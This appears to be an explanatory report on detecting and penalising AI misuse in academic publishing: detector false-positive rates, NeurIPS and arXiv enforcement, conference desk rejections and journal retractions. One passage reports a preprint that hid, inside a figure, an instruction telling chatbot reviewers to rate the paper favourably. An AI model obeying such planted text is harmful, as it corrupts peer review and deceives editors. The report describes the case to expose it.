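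If a conference received 20,000 manuscripts, about as many as ICLR 2026 did, and all were written without AI, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text would flag 200 of them. Researchers estimating overall AI use can correct for this by subtracting one percentage point, but conference chairs can't tell which flagged authors are innocent. Even an error rate of 0.1% would lead to 20 false accusations.

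The risk also grows with the number of papers an author submits. If the errors were random, an author who submitted ten honest papers to the 1% detector would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports this effect in university applications, where false flags were more common per applicant than per essay.

A false flag from an AI-text detector is hard to disprove. Plagiarism software shows the editor the matching passage, and a reference checker identifies a work the editor can look up. An AI-text detector returns only a verdict and a probability, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so nobody can check its evidence. The accused author has to find other proof, such as old drafts.

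Even when a detector correctly flags text as AI-written, the author may have done nothing wrong. A biologist could have a chatbot redraft the whole discussion section, check every sentence, declare the chatbot's use as most journals require, and still get a very high score.

### How often current detectors are wrong

The clearest test of a detector for false alarms uses text from before ChatGPT's release. Hardly anyone could have had a chatbot write it, so any flag can be counted as a mistake. The best commercial detectors do well on this test. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. The research group Epoch AI tried both on 495 passages of blogging, fiction and scientific writing. Neither raised a false alarm, but a third product, Originality.ai, flagged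 19, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

Even with no errors in 306 abstracts, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a conference would wrongly flag 200 of 20,000 honest authors. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an unnamed detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted to ten American Association for Cancer Research journals before ChatGPT was released. It wrongly flagged 40, or 0.22%, which would mean about 43 authors in 20,000.

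Free detectors are far less reliable than Pangram. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago's BFI, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, while Pangram's error rates were close to zero.

Authors who write in a second language are most at risk of being wrongly flagged by AI-text detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 essays written for the Test of English as a Foreign Language. The detectors often classed these essays as AI-generated, but they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. The essays that all seven got wrong had more predictable wording, which was one of the signs of AI writing that detectors relied on.

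Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on papers that second-language authors had sent to a commercial editing service, where one of the three researchers works. Depending on the detector, between 0% and 100% of the papers from before ChatGPT were wrongly flagged. Four detectors based on word predictability flagged almost every paper. A human editor's corrections shifted the results in both directions, raising one detector's false alarms from 25% to 32% of papers and cutting another's from 17% to 8%.

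| Test | Human text | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | Originality.ai | 3.8% |
| Evanko and Di Natale | 18,467 cancer research abstracts | Not named | 0.22% |
| Park and colleagues | Papers by second-language authors, 2018–2022 | 13 public detectors | 0% to 100% |

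Park and colleagues didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, but the cancer journals' figures suggest that the better detectors wrongly flag second-language authors much less often. Even if only a third of those 18,467 abstracts came from such authors, and all 40 mistakes involved them, their error rate would be about 0.65%. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, has reported that second-language writers got significantly more false positives only in texts of under 300 words. The median biomedical abstract has 255 words, so an editor who checks only the abstract will usually be in the range where Turnitin found the bias.

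Even a perfect detector would flag second-language authors more often, because they use AI more. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers had AI help, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries.

Detectors also have trouble telling AI-edited text from AI-written text. Karr and colleagues asked a language model to improve the prose of each abstract, which many journals allow. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Among recent published abstracts that the researchers hadn't edited, Pangram flagged 15%, from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Some of those authors probably did use AI, so these flags aren't necessarily mistakes.

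The editor's settings can matter as much as the choice of product. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "mixed" when it seems part human and part AI. In the study of admissions essays, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted this label as AI use and accepted less confident results.

A determined cheat can usually avoid detection. The three detectors Epoch AI tested missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text, but they missed much more when the model imitated a particular writer. In a study by Karr and colleagues, software that disguises AI writing got nearly all the AI-written abstracts past both detectors. An author who openly uses a chatbot to polish a paper may therefore be more likely to face questions than one who sets out to deceive.

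### A conference that rejected papers on detector scores

NeurIPS (2026) used the AI-text detector Pangram to enforce a rule for its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. The chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions and, for another 123, gave authors the chance to prove they had complied.

Pangram splits a paper into passages and scores it by the share of passages it classes as AI-generated. With its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 43% of the submissions scored at least 90%. The chairs worried that a few AI sentences could get a long passage classed as AI-generated, so they cut the length to about 100 words. That lowered the share of submissions scoring at least 90% to 13%, which put far fewer authors at risk.

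The chairs rejected 77 papers with scores of at least 90%. They rejected another 79 with scores of at least 80% and other evidence against them, such as an author with several solo submissions or another rejected paper. They also rejected 22 papers with scores as low as 50% whose authors had denied using AI or left the question blank. Authors with scores between 80% and 90% and no other evidence against them could submit a version history showing that the ideas were in the paper before they used AI. The chairs ordinarily allowed no appeals of the 178 rejections.

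The evidence that AI wrote much of these papers is strong. As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, and all scored below 50%. The evidence that each author went beyond permitted editing is weaker. It rests on a test in which the chairs had GPT-5.5 edit ten excerpts of human writing in permitted and prohibited ways. Pangram flagged the prohibited edits but none of the permitted ones. However, Karr and colleagues found that it flagged most abstracts after a language model had rewritten them to improve the prose, which NeurIPS lists as a borderline use when the edits are heavy. An author who had done this to a whole paper might have scored above 90% and had no chance to produce the drafts.

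### Evidence that needs no detector

Some manuscripts contain proof that a chatbot wrote part of them. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* quotes a paper in the Elsevier journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* that included the words "certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Liang and colleagues mention that authors had copied "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, along with the chatbot's answer.

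An editor can find such phrases with an ordinary text search and see at once whether they belong there, as they might in a paper about chatbots that quotes them. The phrases don't show that the findings are false, and AI-written text may not contain them.

A placeholder table is more serious. CERN Courier described one that still contained an instruction to fill in the real numbers. An editor can ask for the measurements behind such a table, and an author who ran the experiment can send them.

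Odd substitute phrases are weaker evidence of AI. Retraction Watch describes a paper on coronary artery plaques that used "cardiovascular breakdown" for heart failure and "attractive resonance" for magnetic resonance. Authors produce these "tortured phrases" by swapping in synonyms so that plagiarism software won't recognize copied text. The paper came out in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, and the journal had to correct its own retraction notice, apparently because it had overlooked how old the practice is. Tortured phrases are a good reason to look for the original text, but they may come from software much older than ChatGPT.

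Hiding instructions to a chatbot in a paper is clearly deliberate, whereas leaving in a chatbot's remark can be an accident. Retraction Watch reports that the researcher Nick Brown found an instruction to give the paper a good review inside a figure in a preprint, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. It was meant for any chatbot to which a reviewer might upload the paper. The publisher retracted the journal version.

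### Invented data

Invented data is harder to detect than a nonexistent reference. If a biologist reports that a drug slowed cell growth by 23%, an editor has nowhere to look up the experiment, and another laboratory that gets 5% may have used different cells.

Editors can test whether a paper's numbers are possible. For example, 20 patients who rate their pain in whole numbers can't have an average rating of 3.47. Their ratings must add up to a whole number, so the average has to be a multiple of 0.05. Editors can also use statistical tests to find duplicated rows or final digits that occur unevenly.

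Such tests catch careless inventions. A chatbot that fills a table with plausible averages can easily include an impossible one, but averages calculated from invented patient records will pass. A mistyped number can also cause a failure. Little is known about how often these tests catch AI-generated datasets or how many journals run them routinely.

Editors can also ask for the raw data. In *Fake publications in biomedical science*, Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025) had an experienced editor read 215 neurology articles, 44 of which the editor considered suspicious. They sent their authors a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they would provide original data on request, and sent it to 48 authors of unsuspicious papers for comparison. Only one of the 44 answered the question about data, despite repeated warnings that not replying could lead to retraction. In the comparison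 group, 46 of the 48 answered it.

The study didn't independently establish that the 44 papers were fake, and researchers can have innocent reasons for not replying. Still, Sabel and colleagues cite work on a pharmacology journal in which requests for data exposed 100 fake papers from 2019 and 2020. Such requests will probably become less effective as AI makes convincing spreadsheets easier to produce. Files that come straight from an instrument, or samples that another laboratory can retest, are harder to fake, but few editors have the time or expertise to examine them.

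### Images

Image-screening software mostly looks for duplication, such as the same photograph of cells used to represent two different experiments. Evanko's *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* describes how nine journals of the American Association for Cancer Research used the program Proofig from January 2021 to May 2022. Editors ran 1,367 manuscripts through it shortly before acceptance, reviewed what it found and contacted authors about 207 of them.

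Only 12 of the queries proved wrong. This reflects the combined accuracy of the software and the editors, because the editors had already discarded the software's weaker findings. Authors attributed 131 of the duplications to honest mistakes, such as mixing up files, and 58 to deliberate choices about presentation. In five cases the authors gave no explanation or said they were still investigating, and those manuscripts were withdrawn or rejected. The journals had the authors fix the rest before publication.

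In a comparison on 27 manuscripts, editors using the software took 4.4 minutes per manuscript and found 11 duplications, compared with 8 minutes and five duplications without it.

These results don't carry over to images that AI generates. A new picture of cells that never existed isn't a copy of anything, so a search for duplicates won't detect it. The best protection is to ask for the original, unedited files, which the rules of Elsevier and the JAMA Network already provide for, but this depends on an editor becoming suspicious first.

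### Red flags for paper mills

Sabel and colleagues also tried to identify fake papers without examining the research at all. A paper gets one point for each of these features:

- the corresponding author uses a private email address
- the author works at a hospital
- the country has at least 20 retractions for paper-mill activity
- the institution has published no more than 200 papers in all.

A paper loses a point if its institution has published more than 1,000 papers, or if the paper has more than 15 authors. The rule flags any paper with more than two points.

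They tested the rule on 400 known fakes and 400 papers from 2000 and 2010 that they presumed to be genuine. It flagged 94% of the fakes and 11.5% of the others. When they applied it to 1,000 papers from 2023, it flagged 16.3%. Correcting for the false alarms gives the share of real fakes:

(0.163 − 0.115) / (0.94 − 0.115) = 0.058

By this estimate, 5.8% of biomedical papers are fake, or about 107,800 in 2023. Only about one in three flagged papers would be fake.

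The estimate is very sensitive to the rate of false alarms, which make up most of the flags. If the rule wrongly flagged 14% of honest papers in 2023 instead of 11.5%, the estimated share of fakes would halve to 2.9%. A higher rate is quite possible. A simpler version of the rule, based on a private email address and a hospital affiliation, wrongly flagged 1% of the papers from 2000 and 8% of those from 2010, so honest papers may have become more likely to be flagged over time.

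The rule is also unfair to individuals. An honest surgeon at a small hospital in Iran who uses a private email address gets four points before anyone has read the paper. Sabel and colleagues accept that a flag is not proof, and recommend that editors use the rule to choose which papers to examine more closely. The surgeon could then clear the paper by sending the patient records with the names removed.

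## Submission bans and limits

Journals, conferences and preprint servers can reject a paper or ban its author without asking a university to investigate. Because they decide what they publish, they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Their penalties are much quicker than a misconduct case but often rest on less evidence. arXiv has introduced three such measures within a year: a rule against computer science review papers that haven't been peer-reviewed, a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, and a monthly limit on submissions.

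### Review and position papers in computer science

On 31 October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles (summaries of other people's research) and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. This was in effect a new rule, though arXiv's announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), calls it an update to moderation practice. Elazar and Antoniak point out that arXiv justified the change by citing a rise in AI-written reviews but gave no figures.

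They tested that justification on arXiv's own papers. A language model sorted the papers into reviews and non-reviews using only titles and abstracts, the same information arXiv's first automatic filter uses. They ran Pangram on the abstracts of 100 papers a month. In 2025 it flagged 43.3% of computer science reviews as AI-written, compared with 23.3% of other papers, so arXiv was right that reviews were more likely to come from a chatbot.

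Elazar and Antoniak put arXiv's 2025 computer science totals at about 12,000 reviews and 141,000 other papers, and estimate that AI wrote 4,783 of the reviews and 26,801 of the other papers. Applying their percentages to those totals gives about 5,200 and 32,900 instead, but either way there were roughly six other AI-written papers for every AI-written review. A rule that covers only reviews therefore misses about 85% of the AI-written papers. It also holds back about 1.3 reviews that Pangram classified as human-written for every one it flagged as AI-written.

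Limits on reviews and position papers affect some fields much more than others. These types of paper make up 49.2% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category, compared with 2.4% in Computer Vision.

The study has two weaknesses that affect the comparison. First, a paper with an AI-written abstract may not be AI-written itself. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58% of them. This lowers the totals for both reviews and other papers, but it doesn't support arXiv's case, because the proportion was slightly lower for reviews (51%) than for other papers (59%). Second, the study covers only papers that arXiv posted, because its authors asked for data on submissions and didn't get it. If moderators were already turning away large numbers of AI-written reviews, the study leaves out the time they spent on them, which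 could support arXiv's case.

The study also does not measure fabrication. In Topaz's audit of biomedical papers, reviews had a 57% higher rate of nonexistent references than other papers. If the same were true in computer science, reviews would still contain only about 12% of the nonexistent references, because there are so few reviews.

arXiv's rule on surveys is easier to defend as a way to save moderators time on each submission than as a way to keep out most AI-written papers, since most of those are not surveys. A moderator can confirm that a journal accepted a survey much faster than they can judge its quality.

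### The one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban in a thread on X in May 2026. Tay notes that it didn't appear on a formal arXiv page, though Dietterich also explained it to *Nature*. He told the journal that arXiv had already been penalising breaches of its code of conduct, but had no standard sanctions for misuse of generative AI until recently, and was publicising them as a deterrent. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, similarly described the ban to CERN Courier in July as enforcing existing rules.

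Researchers risk the ban when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a chatbot's output. Dietterich's examples, which the technology news site 404 Media reproduced, are nonexistent references, a chatbot's remarks to its user, and a note telling the author to replace illustrative data with real numbers. The Next Web, another technology news site, explains that researchers may still use a chatbot to draft, edit and analyse.

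These examples aren't equally strong evidence. A chatbot's offer to make further changes must have come from a chatbot, and it stays in the paper only if nobody read that passage properly. A nonexistent reference shows that the author didn't look the work up, but the author may have copied it from an older paper or a false Google Scholar entry without using AI. One such reference in a list of forty is hardly incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output, even though Dietterich lists it as an example. Several in one list, with plausible titles and mismatched authors, would be much harder to explain without AI.

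arXiv finds cases in two ways. An algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can file a code of conduct complaint about a paper that got through. If a moderator finds the evidence and a section chair confirms it, the author faces the ban. Authors can appeal, and Dietterich told *Nature* that the moderators will consider their appeals. Sigurðsson says that possible tools are easy to come by. The work lies in testing them and putting them into service, because they soon go out of date as AI changes and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

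**Co-authors.** arXiv normally holds every co-author responsible for the whole paper if they all agreed to be listed. It treats adding someone's name without their knowledge as major misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions concerned.

arXiv wouldn't suspend everyone in a collaboration of thousands, such as those in particle physics. It would leave the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main penalty. arXiv would then inspect that member's submissions closely and might also suspend that person. Sigurðsson says this has come up several times, in some cases because a member skipped the collaboration's internal review and in others because an outsider added the collaboration's name. He describes no such exception for a team of forty.

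The two accounts differ on what happens after the one-year ban. Dietterich announced that a banned author's later submissions must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue, and he mentioned no end to this requirement. According to Sigurðsson, the author can ask for reinstatement, arXiv will require peer-reviewed work only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and it typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. The physics blog 4gravitons (2026), which supports the ban, calls this stage a kind of probation.

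Under Sigurðsson's version, a laboratory head with six papers accepted a year would be free of restrictions about six months after the ban ended, while a doctoral student with one accepted a year would have to wait three years. Under Dietterich's version, the restrictions would be permanent for both.

According to CERN Courier, arXiv's rejection rate has risen, and the number of submissions held for closer review has risen faster. The report gives no count of suspensions.

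### Two submissions a month

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these months generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced a cap from 1 October. Sigurðsson blames the surge mainly on AI tools, the Chinese news site The Paper (2026) reports.

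arXiv now limits each submitter to two papers per calendar month across all subjects. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics network Mathstodon. Wen (2026), who writes for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that arXiv counts rejected papers because they take up moderators' time too. A limit of three active submissions at a time, in force since 2024, still applies.

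Before the cap, moderators used their own judgment to slow down people who submitted papers much faster than a person could practically write them, Boboris writes. AI tools have made it much less clear how fast a person can write papers. Gault (2026), also of 404 Media, quotes Dietterich's complaint that a fairly small group of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. arXiv describes many of the new papers as thin, as slices of a single study, or as dense AI-written text.

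The cap applies regardless of what a paper contains, so no one has to judge whether AI wrote it, and the cap can't lead to a false accusation. But someone could post 24 papers a year with invented references in every one, and a careful mathematician who finishes three papers in June has to hold one back until July.

arXiv's limit is also easy to get round because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers. Five people who put their names on one another's papers could submit ten a month between them. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that the ACL conferences share, closes this loophole by limiting authorship.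 No one may be an author on more than 20 submissions, or first or joint-first author on more than five, whoever uploads them.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap in principle. With AI tools and automated laboratories, she argues, a researcher can go from question to result in days, and the amount of science that enters the record each month now depends on how much time volunteers have to moderate it. This is a fair description, and arXiv more or less accepts it. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what good practice for authors should be. The cap has little effect on most researchers, since a third paper can wait until the next month or be submitted by a co-author who is still under the cap, but it affects people who work alone more.

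### Desk rejection at conferences

Conferences mostly punish the paper. The author loses a publication and several months, and can try again elsewhere.

ACL 2026 rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, and it didn't need to show that anyone had used AI. Its chairs said that a nonexistent reference breaks the society's ethics policy whether a person or a language model produced it. This avoids arXiv's difficulty with authors who copied a bad reference from somewhere else. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) defines fabrication as making up data or results, without mentioning references. But it makes authors responsible for everything they submit, and it lets them use AI to search the literature only under the usual requirements for accurate citation.

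ACL sends the rejected papers through normal resubmission, so an author can correct the list and have the work reviewed again, but must start over.

*Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (Reiter, 2026) describes how ACL Rolling Review now handles nonexistent references. Software flags suspect references, and the senior reviewers check the flagged papers by hand. Any paper with a nonexistent reference is desk-rejected, and the organisers may also reject the same authors' other submissions. A student with five first-author papers under review could lose all five because of one bad reference. Co-authors on the other four could lose their papers too, though they may never have seen the faulty list.

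*Transactions of the ACL* (TACL), where Reiter is an editor-in-chief, was still exploring ways to screen references. In some months TACL desk-rejects two-thirds of its submissions, most often for breaking format rules. One rejected submission was a 40-page Word document unrelated to language technology. Reiter assumes an AI agent had sent it to many journals at once.

Reiter came to the job sceptical of desk rejection, having had papers unfairly rejected that way, and thought authors deserved feedback after months of work. The volume of submissions changed that view, and Reiter now sees no obligation to give feedback on papers that a chatbot wrote or that people wrote only to lengthen their CVs. A second editor at the journal checks every desk rejection except those for format. Reiter considers it bad practice to reject a paper as AI-written on a detector's score alone, which is roughly what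 the NeurIPS chairs did with 77 position papers.

Hidden instructions to AI reviewers are also grounds for desk rejection. A reader asked whether authors could plant a harmless one to catch reviewers who use chatbots. Reiter advised against it because some venues may reject any paper with a hidden instruction, whatever its purpose.

ICLR 2026, which checked its flagged papers most carefully, penalized only the papers. The table compares these penalties with arXiv's ban and two journals' penalties.

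| Gatekeeper | What the author did | What the author loses | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Submitted unchecked AI output | A year's access | Appeal; reinstatement, in some cases after about three peer-reviewed papers |
| ICLR 2026 | Cited a nonexistent work | The submission | Appeal |
| ACL 2026 | Cited a nonexistent work | The accepted paper | Normal resubmission |
| ACL Rolling Review | Cited a nonexistent work | The submission, possibly all others under review | None that Reiter mentions |
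| *Review of International Political Economy* | Submitted false references | The submission | No resubmission of that paper |
| *Science Technology and Engineering* | Forged references, including deliberate miscitation | The paper, and three years' to permanent access | None that Yue mentions |

### A journal that excludes authors for years

Yue reports that the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* rejects or retracts work with forged references, and that when it rejects such a submission, the editors also enter its authors in a database of dishonest authors.

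At any stage, the editors will also bar every author involved from submitting to any of the publishing society's journals, for three to five years or permanently, depending on the circumstances. If they think it necessary, they will write to the research office at the author's institution, the institution that hosts the project, and the funder. Authors bear any consequences for a thesis or funded project that relied on the paper.

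The journal's policy is much stricter than arXiv's ban and covers more conduct. Its definition of forgery includes padding a reference list with works the author never read, so in theory an author could be excluded for three years for citing a real paper without reading it. Yue gives no case in which the editors have used these penalties.

Notifying the employer and funder is probably the most serious measure on the list. An author banned by one society can still submit to another's journals, but a letter to the university can lead to an investigation and dismissal. The university can also examine drafts and chat logs to assess intent.

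### The arguments for and against bans

Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies paper mills, welcomed the arXiv ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). She said research has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them. She thinks the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills, not legitimate authors, and she has found a rise in preprints submitted to inflate citation counts.

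The arXiv ban will probably catch mostly careless researchers using their real names, rather than paper mills. Topaz thinks many biomedical papers with one or two nonexistent references reflect honest mistakes. A mill's customers usually want a journal article, so they can manage without arXiv. Someone who posts papers only to generate citations can use another name, although this has been harder since January 2026, when arXiv began requiring newcomers to get an endorsement from an existing author. Before that, an academic email address was enough.

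Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. He told Times Higher Education that Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply thousands of affected manuscripts a year, and that staff would have to judge each one and handle the appeals. If only 1% of the submissions in September 2026 had a nonexistent reference, arXiv would have had about 400 cases that month. arXiv could save work by pursuing only some cases, but Richardson thinks authors would then have little reason to change.

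ScienceAlert, a science news site, reported the objection that it seems harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of co-authors for one colleague's fabricated reference, because specialists in a large team each work on their own part and trust the others. An academic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* makes a similar point about economics, where errors get in as papers go back and forth between many co-authors.

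Holding all co-authors responsible for fabricated references is reasonable because the reference list is the one part of a paper that any of them can check. A statistician may be unable to judge the chemistry but can find out whether a cited paper exists. That doesn't mean everyone should get the same penalty. arXiv already asks very large collaborations to identify the member responsible, and could ask a team of ten to do the same.

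A one-year ban is long for a first offence. The same Times Higher Education article mentions two American lawyers whom an appeals court suspended for six months after they repeatedly filed briefs citing invented cases. Their suspension barred them from appearing before the court, though, while a banned researcher can keep working and still publish in journals.

ScienceAlert also objects that nobody gets banned for posting discredited theories or bad arguments, which may mislead readers more than a false reference does. That is true, but moderators don't have time to settle whether an argument is bad, and if they tried, they would sometimes ban people for being unorthodox. Whether a cited work exists is a question of fact, and an author can dispute the finding by producing a copy.

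A banned author can post the same paper on another server or submit it to a journal. One reply, quoted in *Nature*, is that this is no reason for arXiv to host it. That is fair as far as arXiv's own readers are concerned, but a ban helps the literature as a whole only if it makes authors more careful or if the next venue checks references.

Richardson adds that arXiv exists to share papers quickly, before review, so gatekeeping is an awkward role for it. In computer science, however, a paper on arXiv now carries some of the status that a journal or conference paper used to. A ban therefore hurts much more in that field than in fields where arXiv is just a convenience.

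### When checking pays

Richardson's point about deterrence can be put as a sum. Suppose an author has let a chatbot work on a list of forty references. Let h be the chance that the list now contains a nonexistent reference, d the chance that arXiv notices it and bans the author, L the cost of the ban in hours of work, and t the hours it takes to check the list. Checking is worth the author's time if

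h × d × L > t, or d > t / (h × L)

There are no good measurements of any of these, so the numbers here, including an h of 20%, are only illustrative. Looking up forty titles by hand at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, while running a reference checker and looking up what it flags takes perhaps 15 minutes. The harm from a ban varies most. To avoid one, a computer scientist who relies on arXiv might give up 200 hours, or five working weeks, while a researcher who publishes mainly in journals might give up 20 hours, and someone who can submit under another name might give up two.

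| Author | Cost of a ban | Chance of a ban at which checking by hand pays | Same, with a reference checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on arXiv | 200 hours | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Publishes mainly in journals | 20 hours | 33% | 6% |
| Can use another name | 2 hours | Never pays | 63% |

If arXiv receives 5,000 papers with nonexistent references in a year and bans authors over 50 of them, then d, the share of these papers that lead to a ban, is 1%. On these figures, only authors who rely on arXiv and use a reference checker have a selfish reason to check. If arXiv issued bans over about 170 papers a year, or three a week, authors who rely on it and check by hand would have one too. This partly answers Richardson, because arXiv could pursue a small fraction of cases and still give the authors who depend on it most a reason to be careful. It would need to pursue ten times as many to have the same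 effect on those who publish mainly in journals.

In theory, joint responsibility strengthens the incentive to check. If five co-authors would each lose 200 hours, a single 80-minute check protects 1,000 hours of their combined time, so the break-even chance falls from 3.3% to about 0.7%. But each co-author may assume that another has already done the check.

The calculation works only if authors have some idea of d and h. An author who has never heard of anyone being banned will guess that d is close to zero, and arXiv could easily correct that guess by publishing a count of suspensions. The larger problem is h, because authors who trust the chatbot believe their reference list is sound, and no penalty will make them check for an error they don't think is there. The ban has more effect on authors who suspect a problem but can't be bothered to look.

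Cutting the time from 80 minutes to 15 changes the break-even chance as much as making the ban more than five times as severe, without punishing anyone. arXiv could run the check itself. At RefChecker's four cents a paper, checking September's submissions would have cost about $1,600. Moderators couldn't deal with the results, since even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce some 16,000 wrong flags a month. Authors could, because that is less than one wrong flag per paper and they should have the cited works to hand. Some would probably clear a flag by swapping in a real paper they hadn't read, which would turn a nonexistent reference into a miscitation.

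## Correcting and retracting published papers

A journal can reject a submission that has nonexistent references and tell only its authors. Once a paper is published, people may have cited it or relied on it, so the editor has to explain publicly what is wrong. COPE's guidance covers most of the steps. But publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the papers with nonexistent references that Topaz's group found, and specialists disagree about whether one such reference justifies retraction.

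### What an editor should do

Suppose the biologist's paper is published with its two nonexistent references, and a librarian who can't find one of them writes to the journal. Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the journal's editor decides whether to retract, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. The publisher can help investigate, recommend an outcome and issue the notice jointly, but COPE wants business interests kept out of the decision.

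The editor should look up all forty references, not just the one the librarian reported. At Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, a colleague asked the librarian Jessica Waite for help with two references that nobody could find. Waite looked up the whole list and found that 12 of its 14 references didn't exist, Retraction Watch reported.

It also helps to compare the published reference list with the one the authors submitted. Compton (2026) points out in *Broken citation or academic misconduct?* that reference managers, publishers' metadata, indexing systems and broken DOI links can all cause discrepancies. If the submitted list was sound and the journal's production process introduced the errors, the authors don't need to explain them.

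If the two works don't exist, the editor asks all the authors how the references got into the paper. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's director of research integrity, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have shown where the errors came from, such as a translation tool, and that the rest of the paper is reliable. In those cases, Springer Nature corrects the paper. More often, Graf said, nonexistent references reflect broader problems with the content.

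Many authors don't respond to a retraction or don't agree with it. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, studied 335 retracted journal articles about AI, which aren't necessarily articles that AI helped to write. In the 96 cases where they could establish how the authors responded, 43 sets of authors never replied, 34 objected to the retraction and 15 fully agreed with it. COPE tells editors not to delay a retraction because authors or their institutions are slow or uncooperative.

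The editor then has to judge how much of the paper depends on the bad references. If the biologist cited a nonexistent paper to show that a disease is common, removing the reference changes nothing else. If the nonexistent paper is the only source for the drug dose in the experiment, the editor needs to know where the dose came from. In a review article, losing a few references can leave the conclusion unsupported.

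COPE's criteria, as Science Editor summarises them, allow a correction for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions and is unrelated to misconduct. Retraction requires clear evidence of unreliable findings or misconduct. Neither Science Editor nor Retraction Watch lists nonexistent references among COPE's grounds for retraction, so an editor who retracts a paper over them has to cite another ground.

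Editors could possibly retract a paper with fabricated citations for undisclosed AI involvement, but they would have to show that AI was involved. Another possible ground is citation manipulation, which COPE's 2025 update names as a form of compromised publication, according to ALPSP, a trade association for scholarly publishers. The term usually means adding citations to raise someone's citation count, though, and a citation to a nonexistent paper is more often a mistake than an attempt to do that. COPE scheduled a discussion of questioned citations, including fabricated ones, for its forum on 22 June 2026, according to Academic Jobs' *COPE Forum June 2026 Focuses on Citation Integrity Questions* (2026).

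If the inquiry will take several months, COPE advises the editor to publish an expression of concern. The editor can later withdraw it, replace it with a correction or retraction, or leave it in place permanently if the question can't be settled. When retracting an article, journals should explain why, cite the article in full, and keep it publicly available with a clear label, according to ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*. COPE adds that the retraction notice should be free to read.

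Under COPE's *Fabricated data in a published article* (2023), an editor who suspects fabrication and gets an unsatisfactory explanation tells all the authors that the journal intends to contact their institution, then asks the institution to investigate. ICMJE also warns editors not to assume that earlier papers by someone who fabricated data are valid, and says they may ask the institution to vouch for those published in their journals.

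COPE sets no deadlines. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose complaints have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that a journal should publish its notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract, a step that can now take many months. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely for a fixed limit. Her point is fair for the inquiry, but it doesn't explain why a journal would need months to publish a notice afterward.

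### Seven cases

In most documented cases, a reader noticed the problem and a journalist chose to report it, so these cases can't show how often journals correct or retract papers. They do show how differently journals treat similar problems.

| Publication | False references found | Public report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Dental Journal* | 1 | January 2026 | Corrected in March 2026 |
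| *Disability Studies Quarterly* | False citations of six scholars | September 2026 | Retracted by 31 March 2026 |
| World Bank report on obesity | 14 of 148 academic references | December 2025 | Removed for review |
| *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, on bowel surgery | 12 of 14 | March 2026 | Under investigation in March 2026 |
| *Journal of Further and Higher Education* editorial | At least 9 of 31 | September 2026 | Retracted on 12 November 2026 |
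| *Biology of Sport*, two papers | 2 and 16 | Late 2026 | Corrections promised |
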